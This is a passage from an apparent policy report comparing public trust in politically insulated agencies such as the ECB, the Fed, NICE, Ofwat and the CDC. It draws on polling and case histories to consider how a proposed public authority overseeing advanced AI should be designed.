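An experiment on German energy companies comes closer to measuring trust in the agency itself. Krause, Ivanov and Sidki (2023) tested whether believing that local energy providers are under political influence affects trust in them, using a sample of 2,023 Germans. Some of these providers belong to municipalities but operate as companies under private law. They describe the effect as small. However, energy companies mostly provide a routine service, and the experiment did not test trust in an agency that had made an unpopular decision on a government's behalf.

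Although direct measurements are lacking, the ECB's history gives some reason to doubt that an agency loses trust whenever it takes the blame. In the lending countries, which include Germany, France and Austria, most of the fall in trust had already happened by November 2012, only four months after the ECB took the lead. Trust fell only a little further over the next two years, although the ECB's share of the blame in the press had risen fivefold.

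## Polls and case histories of regulators and health agencies

American pollsters ask people directly what they think of individual agencies, which most researchers who study blame do not do. A few of these agencies are insulated from politics and most are not, so it is easy to make a rough comparison between the two groups.

### Ranking American agencies

*How Americans View Federal Agencies* (Atske, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,062 adults from early autumn 2026. The table shows net favourability, the share with a favourable view of an agency minus the share with an unfavourable one. In the table, an agency counts as insulated if the law lets the president dismiss its leaders only for cause.

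| Agency | Net favourability | Insulated? |
|---|---|---|
| National Park Service | +64 | No |
| National Weather Service | +59 | No |
| Postal Service | +46 | Yes |
| Federal Reserve | +19 | Yes |
| FBI | +12 | No |
| State Department | +9 | No |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | +8 | No |
| Health and Human Services | +6 | No |
| Homeland Security | +1 | No |
| Justice Department | −5 | No |
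| Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | −9 | No |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | −17 or lower | No |

The Postal Service has a board of governors who serve seven-year terms and choose the postmaster general, and it gets most of its money from postage. *Trump v. Slaughter* has put the governors' protection from removal in some doubt. The heads of the FBI and the IRS also have fixed terms, but the president can dismiss them at any time.

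The two insulated agencies average about +33 and the other ten about +12, but with only two insulated agencies, this gap is weak support for insulation. They rank third and fourth, and 9 of the 66 possible pairs of agencies have ranks that add up to seven or less. Two agencies picked at random would therefore do at least this well by this measure about one time in seven.

The main problem is that agencies do different work, and a larger sample of agencies wouldn't solve it. The Park Service and the Weather Service are part of ordinary departments, and people like them better than either insulated body, presumably because one runs beautiful places and the other gives useful forecasts. The IRS collects taxes and ICE arrests people. *Americans' Views of ICE Grow More Negative* (Cerda, 2026) reports that 56 per cent had an unfavourable view of ICE, and a fixed term for its director would probably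 not change many of their minds.

The ranking also depends on the question. Gallup's *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* (2025) put the Postal Service first, with 56 per cent rating its work excellent or good. Fewer than 35 per cent said the same of the Fed, which put it behind the FBI and Homeland Security. Neither question is about trust. YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026) reports how trustworthy people think 25 agencies are, but it leaves out the Fed and the Postal Service. The Park Service (+49) and NASA (+41) ranked highest, so Americans can evidently trust an agency whose head the president may fire.

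### What changes when the president changes

Changes in opinion are more informative than the ranking, because each agency's work stays roughly the same from one year to the next. The earlier test of whether opinion of the Fed follows the president's party can also be applied to agencies that have no insulation, for comparison. Pew Research Center's *Republicans’ Views of Justice Department, FBI Rebound* (2025) has data for this comparison from 2024, under Biden, and August 2025, under Trump. Each party includes people who lean towards it.

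| Favourable view | Republicans | Democrats | Shift in the gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | 41% → 68% | 57% → 26% | 58 points |
| Justice Department | 33% → 51% | 55% → 28% | 45 points |
| Health and Human Services | 33% → 51% | 68% → 47% | 39 points |
| CDC | 33% → 40% | 78% → 69% | 16 points |
| Federal Reserve | 35% → 41% | about 60% both years | about 6 points |

Views of the Fed changed least. Gallup found a similar pattern in September 2025. Democrats rated only three agencies significantly higher than Republicans did, and two of those were the Fed and the Postal Service. The Postal Service was also the only agency whose rating had not worsened among Democrats since 2024. As with the courts in Hungary and Poland, insulation seems to matter most to people who have reason to fear the government in power.

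This is better evidence than the ranking, but there are other explanations. Trump had changed what Homeland Security and the Justice Department did, while the Fed still had the same chair. His attacks on that chair may also have kept Republicans from trusting the Fed more. And confidence in the Fed chair followed the president's party from 2001 to 2023, even though the Fed's legal protection stayed the same. The CDC further complicates the comparison, because it had no insulation, yet its partisan gap moved fairly little until the government began to intervene more openly in its work.

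### NICE and the price of cancer drugs

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which medicines are worth their cost to the National Health Service (NHS) in England. Ministers appoint its chair and supply most of its money, but the law forbids the health secretary from dictating what it recommends. If NICE approves a drug, the NHS must normally start paying for it within three months.

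NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. For most of its history it has usually rejected drugs that cost more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. Suppose a new cancer drug costs £30,000 more than the existing treatment and gives a patient the equivalent of six more months in full health. Its cost per QALY is

£30,000 / 0.5 = £60,000

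so NICE would normally refuse it. The justification is what else the money could do. The economist Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the NHS produces one extra QALY for about £13,000. On that estimate, the £30,000 would buy about 2.3 QALYs elsewhere in the health service, more than four times what the cancer patient gains. But the cancer patient has a name and a family who can talk to a newspaper, while nobody can say which other patients would have received the 2.3.

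Ministers responded to this pressure by making exceptions rather than attacking NICE's independence. In 2005 the health secretary, Patricia Hewitt, pressed local health services to pay for the breast cancer drug Herceptin before NICE had assessed it for early-stage disease. In 2008 NICE provisionally refused four kidney cancer drugs. After a public outcry and a government review, NICE loosened its rules for life-extending treatments for patients near the end of life, and approved one of the four. The coalition government that took office in 2010 set up the Cancer Drugs Fund, which paid for drugs that NICE had rejected or not yet considered.

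The Cancer Drugs Fund had cost about £1.3 billion by 2016. Ajay Aggarwal and colleagues examined the 47 uses of cancer drugs that it covered in early 2015 and found good trial evidence of longer survival for only 18, typically by about three months. In 2016 the government gave NICE control over which drugs could enter the fund. In December 2025, as part of an agreement with the United States on medicine prices, ministers committed to raising NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold to between £25,000 and £35,000. NICE kept its formal protection throughout, but it was not always independent in practice.

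NICE announced the refusals and ministers announced the exceptions, so politicians could take some credit as well as avoid blame, unlike in ordinary blame shifting. We might expect this to hurt trust in NICE, since each exception implied that the refusal had been too harsh.

However, the public seems less opposed to rationing than the headlines suggested. In a survey published in 2013, Warren Linley and Dyfrig Hughes asked 4,118 British adults to divide a fixed budget between different kinds of patients. Respondents gave priority to severe illness and unmet need, but they did not support special funding for cancer drugs or a premium for treatment at the end of life. Politicians had created both partly on the assumption that the public wanted them. But most people encounter NICE by reading about one dying patient, without a budget to divide, and they may well answer differently in that situation.

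The survey measured views on who should get treatment, not trust in NICE. A person could agree with NICE's principles and think it incompetent, or trust its staff completely and still want an exception for a relative. No good series of polls appears to exist on trust in NICE before and after 2005, 2008 or 2010. The case is therefore evidence of how politicians behave when an insulated body's decisions leave identifiable people worse off, but not of what happened to public trust.

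### Ofwat, water bills and sewage

Ofwat regulates the privatised water companies of England and Wales, and every five years it limits what they may charge. It is a government department with no minister at its head. The environment secretary appoints its board but may dismiss members only for incapacity or misbehaviour. The companies fund it through licence fees. Ministers set strategic priorities that Ofwat must follow, but they do not set bills. The reason for this separation, as Majone argued, is that investors need some assurance about future prices.

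In December 2024 Ofwat allowed the average bill to rise by 36 per cent over five years, before inflation. People were already angry about sewage. Storm overflows, the pipes that release untreated sewage into rivers and the sea when sewers are full, ran for about 3.6 million hours in England in 2024. On 21 July 2025 a review led by Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, recommended replacing Ofwat, and the government announced the same day that it would abolish the regulator.

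Most of the evidence is of anger at bills and sewage, which doesn't show that people objected to Ofwat's independence. Ofwat had broadly the same independence for decades while few people paid it any attention. Then water prices changed, and so did the information the public had about sewage. Monitors covered about 7 per cent of England's storm overflows in 2010 and all of them by the end of 2023, so people learned about discharges that companies had been making for years.

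Critics also attacked the Environment Agency over the sewage. It polices pollution and depends more on ministers for its budget than Ofwat does, so greater political control didn't spare it from criticism. Many critics also accused Ofwat of being too close to the water companies, which is a complaint about independence from industry. Rules that stop a minister from firing a regulator don't stop the regulator from sympathising with the firms it supervises. The government planned to merge Ofwat's work into a larger regulator, not to let ministers set bills.

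British polls have repeatedly found large majorities in favour of public ownership of water. This might mean that people would accept more political control, but it could equally mean that they object to private profit. Regular surveys cover trust in the water companies, but there seems to be no good series on trust in Ofwat, and many customers probably don't distinguish the two. A useful survey would have separate questions about the companies, the regulator and whether ministers should set bills. Without one, the case shows at most that independence didn't visibly protect Ofwat from anger about poor results.

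### The CDC in the pandemic

The CDC, the main American public health agency, is part of the Department of Health and Human Services. The president can dismiss its director at any time, and the health secretary can direct its work and replace its outside advisers. Its independence has depended mainly on custom and on politicians' deference to its scientists.

Unlike NICE and Ofwat, the CDC has good survey data. The table uses Gallup's ratings as reported in *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026).

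| Rated the CDC's work excellent or good | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 64% | 40% | 40% | 31% | 26% |
| Republicans and leaners | 70% | 16% | 19% | – | 32% |
| Democrats and leaners | – | – | 65% | 34% | 20% |

Two different groups turned against the CDC. If Republicans and people who lean towards them make up about 45 per cent of adults, their fall of 54 points between 2019 and 2021 lowers the total by

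0.45 × 54 = 24

points, which is the whole decline. From 2024 to 2026 Democrats fell by 45 points and Republicans rose by 13. With 45 per cent of adults on each side, the total should fall by 0.45 × (45 − 13), or about 14 points, and it did.

The first fall fits the argument that agencies lose trust when they make highly visible choices about who gains and who loses. The CDC gave advice on masks and school closures, and in September 2020 it banned many evictions, which protected tenants at their landlords' expense. Insulation can't have caused the fall, because the CDC had very little of it. The White House also interfered with the CDC's pandemic guidance in 2020, so people could have been reacting to the choices, the interference or both.

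Gallup (2021) found that other agencies also lost standing between 2019 and 2021. The Postal Service fell 17 points, the Fed 4 and the Central Intelligence Agency 19. The CDC's 24-point fall was the largest, but the Postal Service also lost a lot even though it is insulated from politics.

People who thought that the CDC had done badly did not necessarily reject its advice. In polls by Harvard and the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, about 75 per cent of respondents trusted the CDC's health recommendations throughout 2022–2025, including those who trusted them "somewhat" (de Beaumont 2026). These polls come close to measuring trust in the agency, whereas ratings of its performance do not.

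### The CDC under political direction

The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee in June 2025. In August Trump fired the agency's director, Susan Monarez, who had refused to resign amid pressure to change vaccine policy. In a YouGov poll a few days later, 46 per cent disapproved of the firing and 31 per cent approved. In January 2026 the CDC announced a new childhood vaccine schedule. Together with changes from the previous October, it cut the number of diseases covered by routine vaccination from 17 to 11. CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines* (2026) reports that a federal judge temporarily blocked the changes that spring.

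| Trust health recommendations from | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CDC, all adults | 77% | 50% |
| CDC, Democrats | 92% | 34% |
| CDC, independents | 77% | 47% |
| CDC, Republicans | 63% | 67% |
| State health department | 80% | 66% |
| Local health department | 82% | 70% |

De Beaumont's figures, from a 2026 survey of 2,205 adults, show that trust in the CDC fell by 27 points and trust in state health departments by 14. Since Kennedy does not run the state departments, the 13-point difference is a rough estimate of the decline specific to the CDC. It is probably too low, because events in Washington may also have reduced some people's trust in state departments. But trust was also declining more widely. Jones (2026), in *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths*, reports record lows for all three branches of government, and KFF, a health research organisation, had found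 trust in health agencies falling before Trump's second term began.

Political direction raised trust in the CDC by 4 points among Republicans, who mostly supported the government, and lowered it by 58 points among Democrats. If people simply trusted an agency that did what they wanted, trust among Republicans should have risen much more. Perhaps many of them had disliked the CDC since the pandemic and saw little reason to forgive it.

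It is harder to say whether people objected to political interference or to the new vaccine policy, though some answers do concern interference. In the same survey, 68 per cent agreed that leaders' personal beliefs had influenced federal health recommendations too much, while only 55 per cent disapproved of the agencies' actions overall. So at least 13 per cent of the public agreed without disapproving of the agencies' actions overall. In January, KFF (2026) found that 38 per cent were confident that the agencies would base decisions on science rather than officials' personal views, and only 34 per cent that they would act without interference from outside interests. The last figure is difficult to interpret because "outside interests" might mean drug companies to some people and politicians to others.

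Kennedy predicted that the new schedule would "rebuild trust in public health". In a KFF poll, 53 per cent of people who had heard at least something about it said it made them trust federal health agencies less, and 14 per cent said it made them trust the agencies more. Even among supporters of Kennedy's Make America Healthy Again movement, as many reported losing trust as gaining it. People are poor judges of what changed their minds, but these answers match the direction of the other polls.

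Political control harmed trust in this case, which indirectly supports insulation but doesn't prove that a better protected CDC would have kept its standing. Legal protection might have prevented the dismissals, but it would not have restored the Republican trust the agency had lost by 2021.

### Comparing the three agencies

| | NICE | Ofwat | CDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal independence | Strong for individual recommendations | Strong | Weak |
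| Visible results | Refusals, but not the treatment that the savings pay for | Bills and, in recent years, sewage | Deaths and restrictions, but not infections prevented |
| Identifiable losers | Patients refused a drug | Nearly every customer | Parents, businesses and landlords in the pandemic |
| Politicians' response | Kept its legal status and made exceptions | Condemned it and announced its abolition | Attacked it, then took control |
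| Surveys of trust over time | None that is good | None that is good | Several |

NICE and the CDC are at a disadvantage because the public can't easily see the good they do. Someone whose drug NICE refuses knows it, but the patients who benefit from the savings don't know that they have benefited, and neither do people who avoid an infection because of the CDC's advice. The National Weather Service has an advantage because anyone can check its forecasts by looking out of the window. Visible results help an agency only when they are good, as Ofwat's case shows.

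Who loses from an agency's decisions may matter more than how many people lose. NICE's refusals affect few people at any one time, yet ministers repeatedly gave way to those people. Ofwat's decisions affect nearly everyone, but each household pays only a little more and can blame the company that sends the bill. During the pandemic, the people who lost from the CDC's advice came to be concentrated in one party, which gave politicians a strong reason to campaign for them.

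Politicians' behaviour is the hardest of the three to assess, because politicians often attack agencies that are already unpopular. The government condemned Ofwat after years of public anger, so its criticism can't have caused most of that anger. The order of events is clearer for the CDC in 2025, when Democrats' trust was high until the government intervened. Experiments on the European Food Safety Authority also suggest that a political attack can lower an agency's legitimacy whether or not the agency gives in.

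All three agencies are well known largely because they became controversial. Pollsters don't ask about dozens of other insulated regulators, which decide on bridge loads, radio frequencies or pension accounting, and people might trust those regulators well enough. A fairer comparison would select agencies by their legal position before looking at their reputation, and use the same poll question about trust in each of them every year. Britain would be a good place to start, since it has many regulators with different degrees of independence and hardly any regular polling on them.

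## Evidence on public trust in an authority over advanced AI

No country has a body with all the powers of an AGI authority, so nobody can measure how insulating one from politics changes public trust in it. Researchers and pollsters have instead asked what kind of body people would trust to oversee advanced AI. Most of the answers come from the United States, and they depend heavily on how the question is worded.

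### Whom people would trust

Two 2026 conference papers use conjoint experiments, which could in principle separate the effect of an AI regulator's independence from that of its expertise. In *Which Agency to Regulate AI?*, Rozas and Pérez-Durán asked a representative sample of 1,200 people in Spain to evaluate imaginary EU regulators. These regulators differed in how their management board and ethics committee represented member states, which interest groups took part and whether their decisions were binding. In *Designing for trust*, Leidorf-Tidå and König vary whole regulatory regimes, each involving different groups, and study which ones people in Lithuania, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden prefer.

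The public abstracts describe these designs but give no results. Neither abstract mentions fixed terms or protection from dismissal, so the experiments may reveal more about who should sit on an AI regulator than about whether politicians should control it. The feature most relevant to insulation is member-state representation in the Spanish study, since governments can direct an agency through their representatives on its board.

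*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports an American survey of 2,000 adults conducted in March and April 2025. On a scale that went up to 10, 78 per cent rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher, and 48 per cent rated it 10. But when asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, more people chose "none of the above" than any other answer. Among those who picked a type of body, more than half chose either a multinational or a public-private partnership, rather than the US government, private firms or another option.

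Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a way of giving no opinion. The answer could also mean that the respondent distrusts everyone on the list, which would be a worse starting point for a new authority.

People who cared more about monitoring were more likely to choose a body that no single government controls. In the researchers' model, each extra point of importance multiplies the odds of choosing an option, rather than "none of the above", by e^β, where β is a coefficient for that option. For a person who rated monitoring at 10 instead of 5, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership were

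e^(5 × 0.208) = 2.8

times as high, while the odds of choosing the US government were e^(5 × 0.111) = 1.7 times as high. Worry about China was associated with a different choice. Five more points of concern about Chinese leadership in AI roughly doubled the odds of choosing the US government and had no significant effect on the odds of choosing a multinational partnership.

A multinational partnership would be insulated from any one president, so this is some evidence that people who take the risks seriously want insulation. But the question covered both operating and overseeing AI systems, and people may want a different body for each.

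Three polls seem to contradict one another. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) reports an April survey of 2,840 registered voters, and Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 adults. The third is Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October. A dash means the published results give no figure.

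| Question | Government | Independent body or experts | AI companies | International body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who should be primarily responsible for AI safety? (April) | 28% | 26% | 43% | – |
| Who should have the final say in a dispute over safety? (June) | 49% | – | 15% | – |
| Which three would you most trust to regulate AI? (October) | 33% (new federal agency) | 48% | 21% | 21% |

Support for companies fell from 43 per cent in April to 15 per cent in June, but opinion probably didn't change that much in two months. The April question used the word "responsible", which can mean having a duty to prevent harm and taking the blame for it. A person can hold a carmaker responsible for its brakes and still want the government to test them. The June question asked who should have power, so it is the better guide to support for an AGI authority.

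Independent experts came first in the October result, but this is weaker support for insulation than it seems, because Navigator Research described them as experts outside both the government and the AI industry. People outside the government cannot normally issue a binding order, so an insulated agency with expert staff falls somewhere between the two most popular options. Respondents could choose up to three options, so between 48 and 81 per cent picked at least one of those two.

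The word "independent" is also ambiguous in this debate. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for "independent" evaluations and for the government to set binding standards (ARI 2026). They meant independent of AI companies. The 89 per cent of Americans who wanted independent reviews of powerful models in the June poll may have meant the same. Much of the apparent support for an independent AI regulator could therefore be compatible with one that takes orders from the president.

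### Party differences

In October, 74 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI. In June, 53 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans wanted the US government to have the final say over companies, although a Republican was president.

Confidence in the government's ability to regulate is more partisan. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the parties were about equally worried about AI but differed widely in their trust in the United States to regulate it. Overall, Pew found that 44 per cent had at least some trust and 47 per cent had little or none. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes a reversal by February 2026, when Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans that the government could regulate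 AI effectively. Republicans' and Democrats' confidence in the Fed chair also long depended on which party held the presidency.

The parties also disagree about whether to coordinate AI regulation internationally. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate it with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone. An international authority would be well insulated from any American president, but many Republicans might distrust it from the start.

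In a September poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, and 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of it (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Only about half of Republicans and Democrats thought their own party was better equipped for the issue. As with the Fed, such distrust of politicians could raise support for insulating an agency without raising trust in the agency itself.

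### How insulated the current and proposed bodies are

The main public bodies that test or regulate advanced AI have little formal independence. The table shows three of them and the office that the FRONTIER Act, a US bill from July 2026, would create.

| Body | Legal position | Who controls its leadership | Power over AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), United States | Part of the Commerce Department | Commerce secretary | Tests them, but cannot block them itself |
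| Under secretary in the July FRONTIER Act | New office in the Commerce Department | Commerce secretary | Writes rules and advises the secretary, who can suspend a model |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | European Commission | Investigates; the Commission can fine a developer or restrict a model |
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a government ministry | Ministers | Set up to test them with companies' agreement, without power to block them |

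CAISI's actual independence also seems low. It was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, when the administration changed its name and purpose (Transformer, *The moratorium fight continues*). In April 2026 the Commerce Department dropped its first choice of director, who had recently worked at Anthropic, an AI company in a dispute with the administration. It instead appointed Chris Fall, an official from Trump's first term (The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports both decisions). Fall left the post within months.

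Political appointees also made the most important decision so far. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter imposing the controls. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes the result as effectively a licensing regime. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes that the administration's review process was officially voluntary.

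Three proposals in Congress would give this power a firmer legal basis. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before release, while FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. Under SAFE, government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the Commerce secretary could block a release. The secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of SAFE's other measures would take 18 months to start.

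All three would give a department under the president a great deal of power. The July version of FRONTIER offers little protection from politics. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the bill created the post of under secretary in a single line of its definitions, let the Commerce secretary fill it without Senate confirmation, and authorised no budget. An earlier draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years and the right to pay technical experts above the usual government scale. Funding and pay matter as much as rules on dismissal, because an office that can't hire people who understand the models will have to rely on what others say about them.

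*Trump v. Slaughter* probably lets the president fire most commissioners at will, so moving the regulator out of the Commerce Department might not protect its head from being fired. Congress could still give the regulator a reliable budget and require it to publish its standards and reasons.

The EU AI Office is insulated from national governments. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from them, so no prime minister can legally order the office to approve a favored domestic company's model. But the office has no separate legal identity to protect it from the commissioners, who also want Europe's AI industry to grow. The UK AI Security Institute has less formal protection. Ministers created it in 2023 without an act of Parliament and changed its name and focus in 2025. Its scientists may still have a lot of freedom in practice, as the CDC's scientists long did, but only by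 custom.

### Comparing an AGI authority with older institutions

Earlier evidence on public trust applies to an AGI authority only to the extent that the authority would resemble the institutions studied. The table compares them on the features that seem to have mattered most.

| | Central bank | Court | Safety regulator | AGI authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public measure of success | Inflation, every month | No agreed measure, but published reasons | Accidents and illness | Very little, since nobody sees a disaster that didn't happen |
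| Visible losers | Borrowers, savers | The losing side, sometimes half the country | Firms, and people refused a product | AI firms and their users, and many workers if it shares out income |
| Salience | Low outside crises | Low for most cases, very high for a few | Low until something fails | Moderate and rising |
| Partisan alignment | Strong in the United States | Strong for the US Supreme Court | Varies, and very strong for the CDC | Weak on the need for rules, stronger on trust in the government |
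| Secrecy | Publishes decisions and records of its meetings | Gives reasons in public | Publishes most findings | High, since test results can help attackers |
| Dependence on those it oversees | Moderate | Low | Often high | Very high, for access to models, data and skilled staff |
| Who would hold the power otherwise | President or finance minister | Government or parliament | Minister, or the firms | AI companies, the president or a foreign government |

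Public opinion on AI has changed fastest in how high a priority people give it. In Navigator Research's polling, the share of Americans who named AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 21 per cent in October 2026, level with crime and taxes. Politicians have tolerated many insulated regulators partly because few people paid attention to those agencies. An AGI authority would probably not have that advantage.

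An AGI authority would also depend unusually heavily on the firms it oversaw for information. The Fed can check a bank's optimistic claims against market prices and official statistics, but an outsider can learn little about an unreleased AI model unless its developer grants access. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on rules requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. A regulator enforcing these rules may be checking a company against a document the company wrote.

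The bills deal with this differently. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent verification organisations to test models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an earlier framework that also relied on private assessors, and argues that with only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent. It adds that a requirement to test every model is only as good as CAISI's ability to keep up. SAFE's embedded evaluators would see more than outsiders could, but they might come to share the outlook of the engineers they work beside, as critics said Ofwat had done with the water companies. Insulation from politicians would therefore solve only part of the problem.

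The last row of the table probably matters most for trust. People judge the Fed's independence partly by comparing the Fed with the president. Some people would compare an AGI authority with the president and others with the head of an AI company, so the same legal design could look like a restraint on politicians to some and a restraint on business to others.

### Blocking a model that failed a safety test

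Suppose an authority tests a new model, finds that it can help people break into power stations, and forbids its release. The ban resembles the regulatory decisions in Feinstein's vignettes, where insulated experts raised perceived legitimacy slightly and a president's involvement sometimes divided people by party. Most people would probably accept the ban if it looked like a technical decision, but they would probably split by party if it looked like the president's.

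The power to block AI systems is itself popular. In the June poll, 83 per cent of Democrats and 80 per cent of Republicans said the government should be able to block an AI system found to pose a risk. But the question described the risk as already established, and in a real dispute the company would deny it.

The Institute for Law & AI argues that even if the export controls that led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's models were justified, the government improvised them from powers meant for other purposes and gave the company no due process. Anthropic had earlier refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. That dispute may have had nothing to do with the controls, but outsiders couldn't rule out a connection without seeing the evidence. Members of Congress from both parties asked in a letter for the legal basis, technical evaluations and criteria behind the decision (Office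 of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

There was no obvious public backlash. In the weeks after the withdrawal, 30 per cent of the public trusted the government more than Anthropic to judge the safety of AI models, while 14 per cent trusted Anthropic more. Among Republicans, the figures were 38 and 9 per cent. Democrats also leaned towards the government, but by less. However, 56 per cent of the public picked neither, and the poll didn't include an insulated agency as an option.

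Even a careful authority could look overcautious. Suppose that 2 per cent of models are dangerous, that the test detects 90 per cent of these, and that it wrongly fails 5 per cent of safe models. The share of blocked models that are really dangerous is then

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 27%

so nearly three in four blocked models would have been safe. Blocking them could still be worthwhile if a dangerous one would do enough damage. But the companies and users who lost the safe models would know what they had lost, while nobody could point to the attacks that the authority had prevented. NICE and the CDC have the same disadvantage.

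An AGI authority is fairly similar to Feinstein's agencies in its use of expert judgement, but much less so in what it can disclose. His successful vignette included a published technical report, but an AGI authority may be unable to publish the details of a dangerous capability. It could publish the test standard in advance and let judges or a legislative committee see the rest. In August, five senators asked the administration for the standards in unclassified form, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). This division seems sensible, but nobody has tested whether the public would accept it in place of full reasons.

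### Rationing computing power

If advanced AI needed more computing power than a country had, the authority would have to divide the available supply among firms, hospitals and the military. The table shows an invented example in which 100 units are available and requests total 130.

| | Units requested | Everyone takes the same percentage cut | Hospitals get all they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
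| Military | 50 | 38.5 | 36.4 |
| Firms | 60 | 46.2 | 43.6 |
| Hospitals | 20 | 15.4 | 20.0 |

Hospitals could show sympathetic patients on television, and protecting them would take only about 2 units each from the military and firms, so a minister would be under great pressure to order that exception. The next exception might protect a car factory threatened with closure, and eventually only those without influence would be rationed. The closest earlier case is NICE, which divides a limited budget among patients. Ministers made similar exceptions for cancer drugs that it had refused.

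The analogy is weaker on what the authority should maximise. NICE can compare a cancer drug with a hip operation in quality-adjusted life years, and many people accept that measure even if they dislike particular results. Hospital treatment, national defence and company profits have no common unit. An expert can estimate how many scans a unit of computing power would produce, but not how many scans are worth giving up for a better air defence system. Without an agreed objective, the argument from credible commitment is also weak.

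In the European conjoint experiment, people wanted experts mainly to design and carry out policy, which suggests a compromise. Experts could measure the shortage and publish several workable plans, and elected politicians could choose one and take responsibility for it. Insulated officials could apply the chosen plan to individual requests, where the temptation to favour a friend is greatest.

The authority would find it hard to keep looking independent. People might judge its independence by who gained from its decisions, as they did with the Danish commission on politicians' pay. If it gave more computing power to the largest AI companies, many people would probably conclude that the companies had captured it, even if the decision was sound. Courts and regulators can answer a suspicion of favouritism by giving reasons, but the evidence for the military's share of computing power would be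 largely secret, so the authority might have to ask people to take its word.

### Sharing the income from AGI

If AGI does much of the work people are now paid to do, a large part of national income could go to the owners of AI companies. A government might then tax the companies or take shares in them, and an authority might decide who receives the money.

Some direct evidence on the first step comes from a June survey in which Verasight asked about a proposal to make AI companies transfer 50 per cent of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. Only a random half of the sample read that the proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders.

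| Support the stock transfer | Sanders not named | Sanders named |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 69% | 64% |
| Republicans | 59% | 48% |

Republican support for the proposal was 11 points lower when it named Sanders, although the policy was identical. Verasight's article doesn't give the number of Republicans, but if they were a third of the sample, the standard error of that difference is about 5 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. This suggests that keeping a prominent politician's name off a plan can protect its support among that politician's opponents, in line with Feinstein's vignettes. The comparison doesn't test insulation, though, because the unnamed version could also have come from Congress.

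People were also judging a proposal that would cost most of them nothing. Few Americans own enough AI stock to lose much, and everyone would own part of the fund. Deciding how to spend the money is harder, because more for displaced workers means less for everyone else. People would also care more about that decision if the payments were larger. A $1 trillion fund that paid out 3 per cent a year would distribute $30 billion, or about $110 for each American adult. At $50 trillion, the payment would be about $5,500, and changes to the formula would become election issues.

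Trust in the ECB fell when its decisions began to affect pensions and savings, though these effects were a by-product of its main work. The whole job of an authority that shares out AGI income would be deciding who gets what, so resentment among those who lose out seems even more likely.

Insulation is better suited to managing the fund. Politicians near an election would be tempted to raise payments and leave less for later, the commitment problem Kydland and Prescott described. Norway sensibly has elected politicians set the rule for how much the government may spend from its oil fund each year, and has the central bank invest the money. Elected control doesn't guarantee generous payments. In 2016 Alaska's governor vetoed about half of that year's payment to residents from the state's oil fund, and the state's politicians have argued about the formula ever since. But Alaskans could vote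 out the people who made those decisions, which they couldn't have done with an appointed board.

### The best case for insulation

Insulation is most valuable when an authority has to establish a fact that someone powerful wants it to get wrong. A president might want a dangerous model released before an election, or a safe one blocked because its developer is an enemy. If officials can be fired for an unwelcome test result, even an honest result is hard to believe. The partisan reversal in confidence in AI regulation is another reason for insulation. An authority whose credibility depends on who is president will always start with much of the country against it, and it may need those people's cooperation in an emergency.

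Political direction lowered trust in the CDC among Democrats far more than it raised trust among Republicans, which supports the argument. If the same happened to an authority about to order an AI system shut down, half the country might not believe the danger was real. Clear rules would also help companies. The senators argued in their letter that such rules would preserve the incentive to build and use trusted American models while still allowing the government to act quickly.

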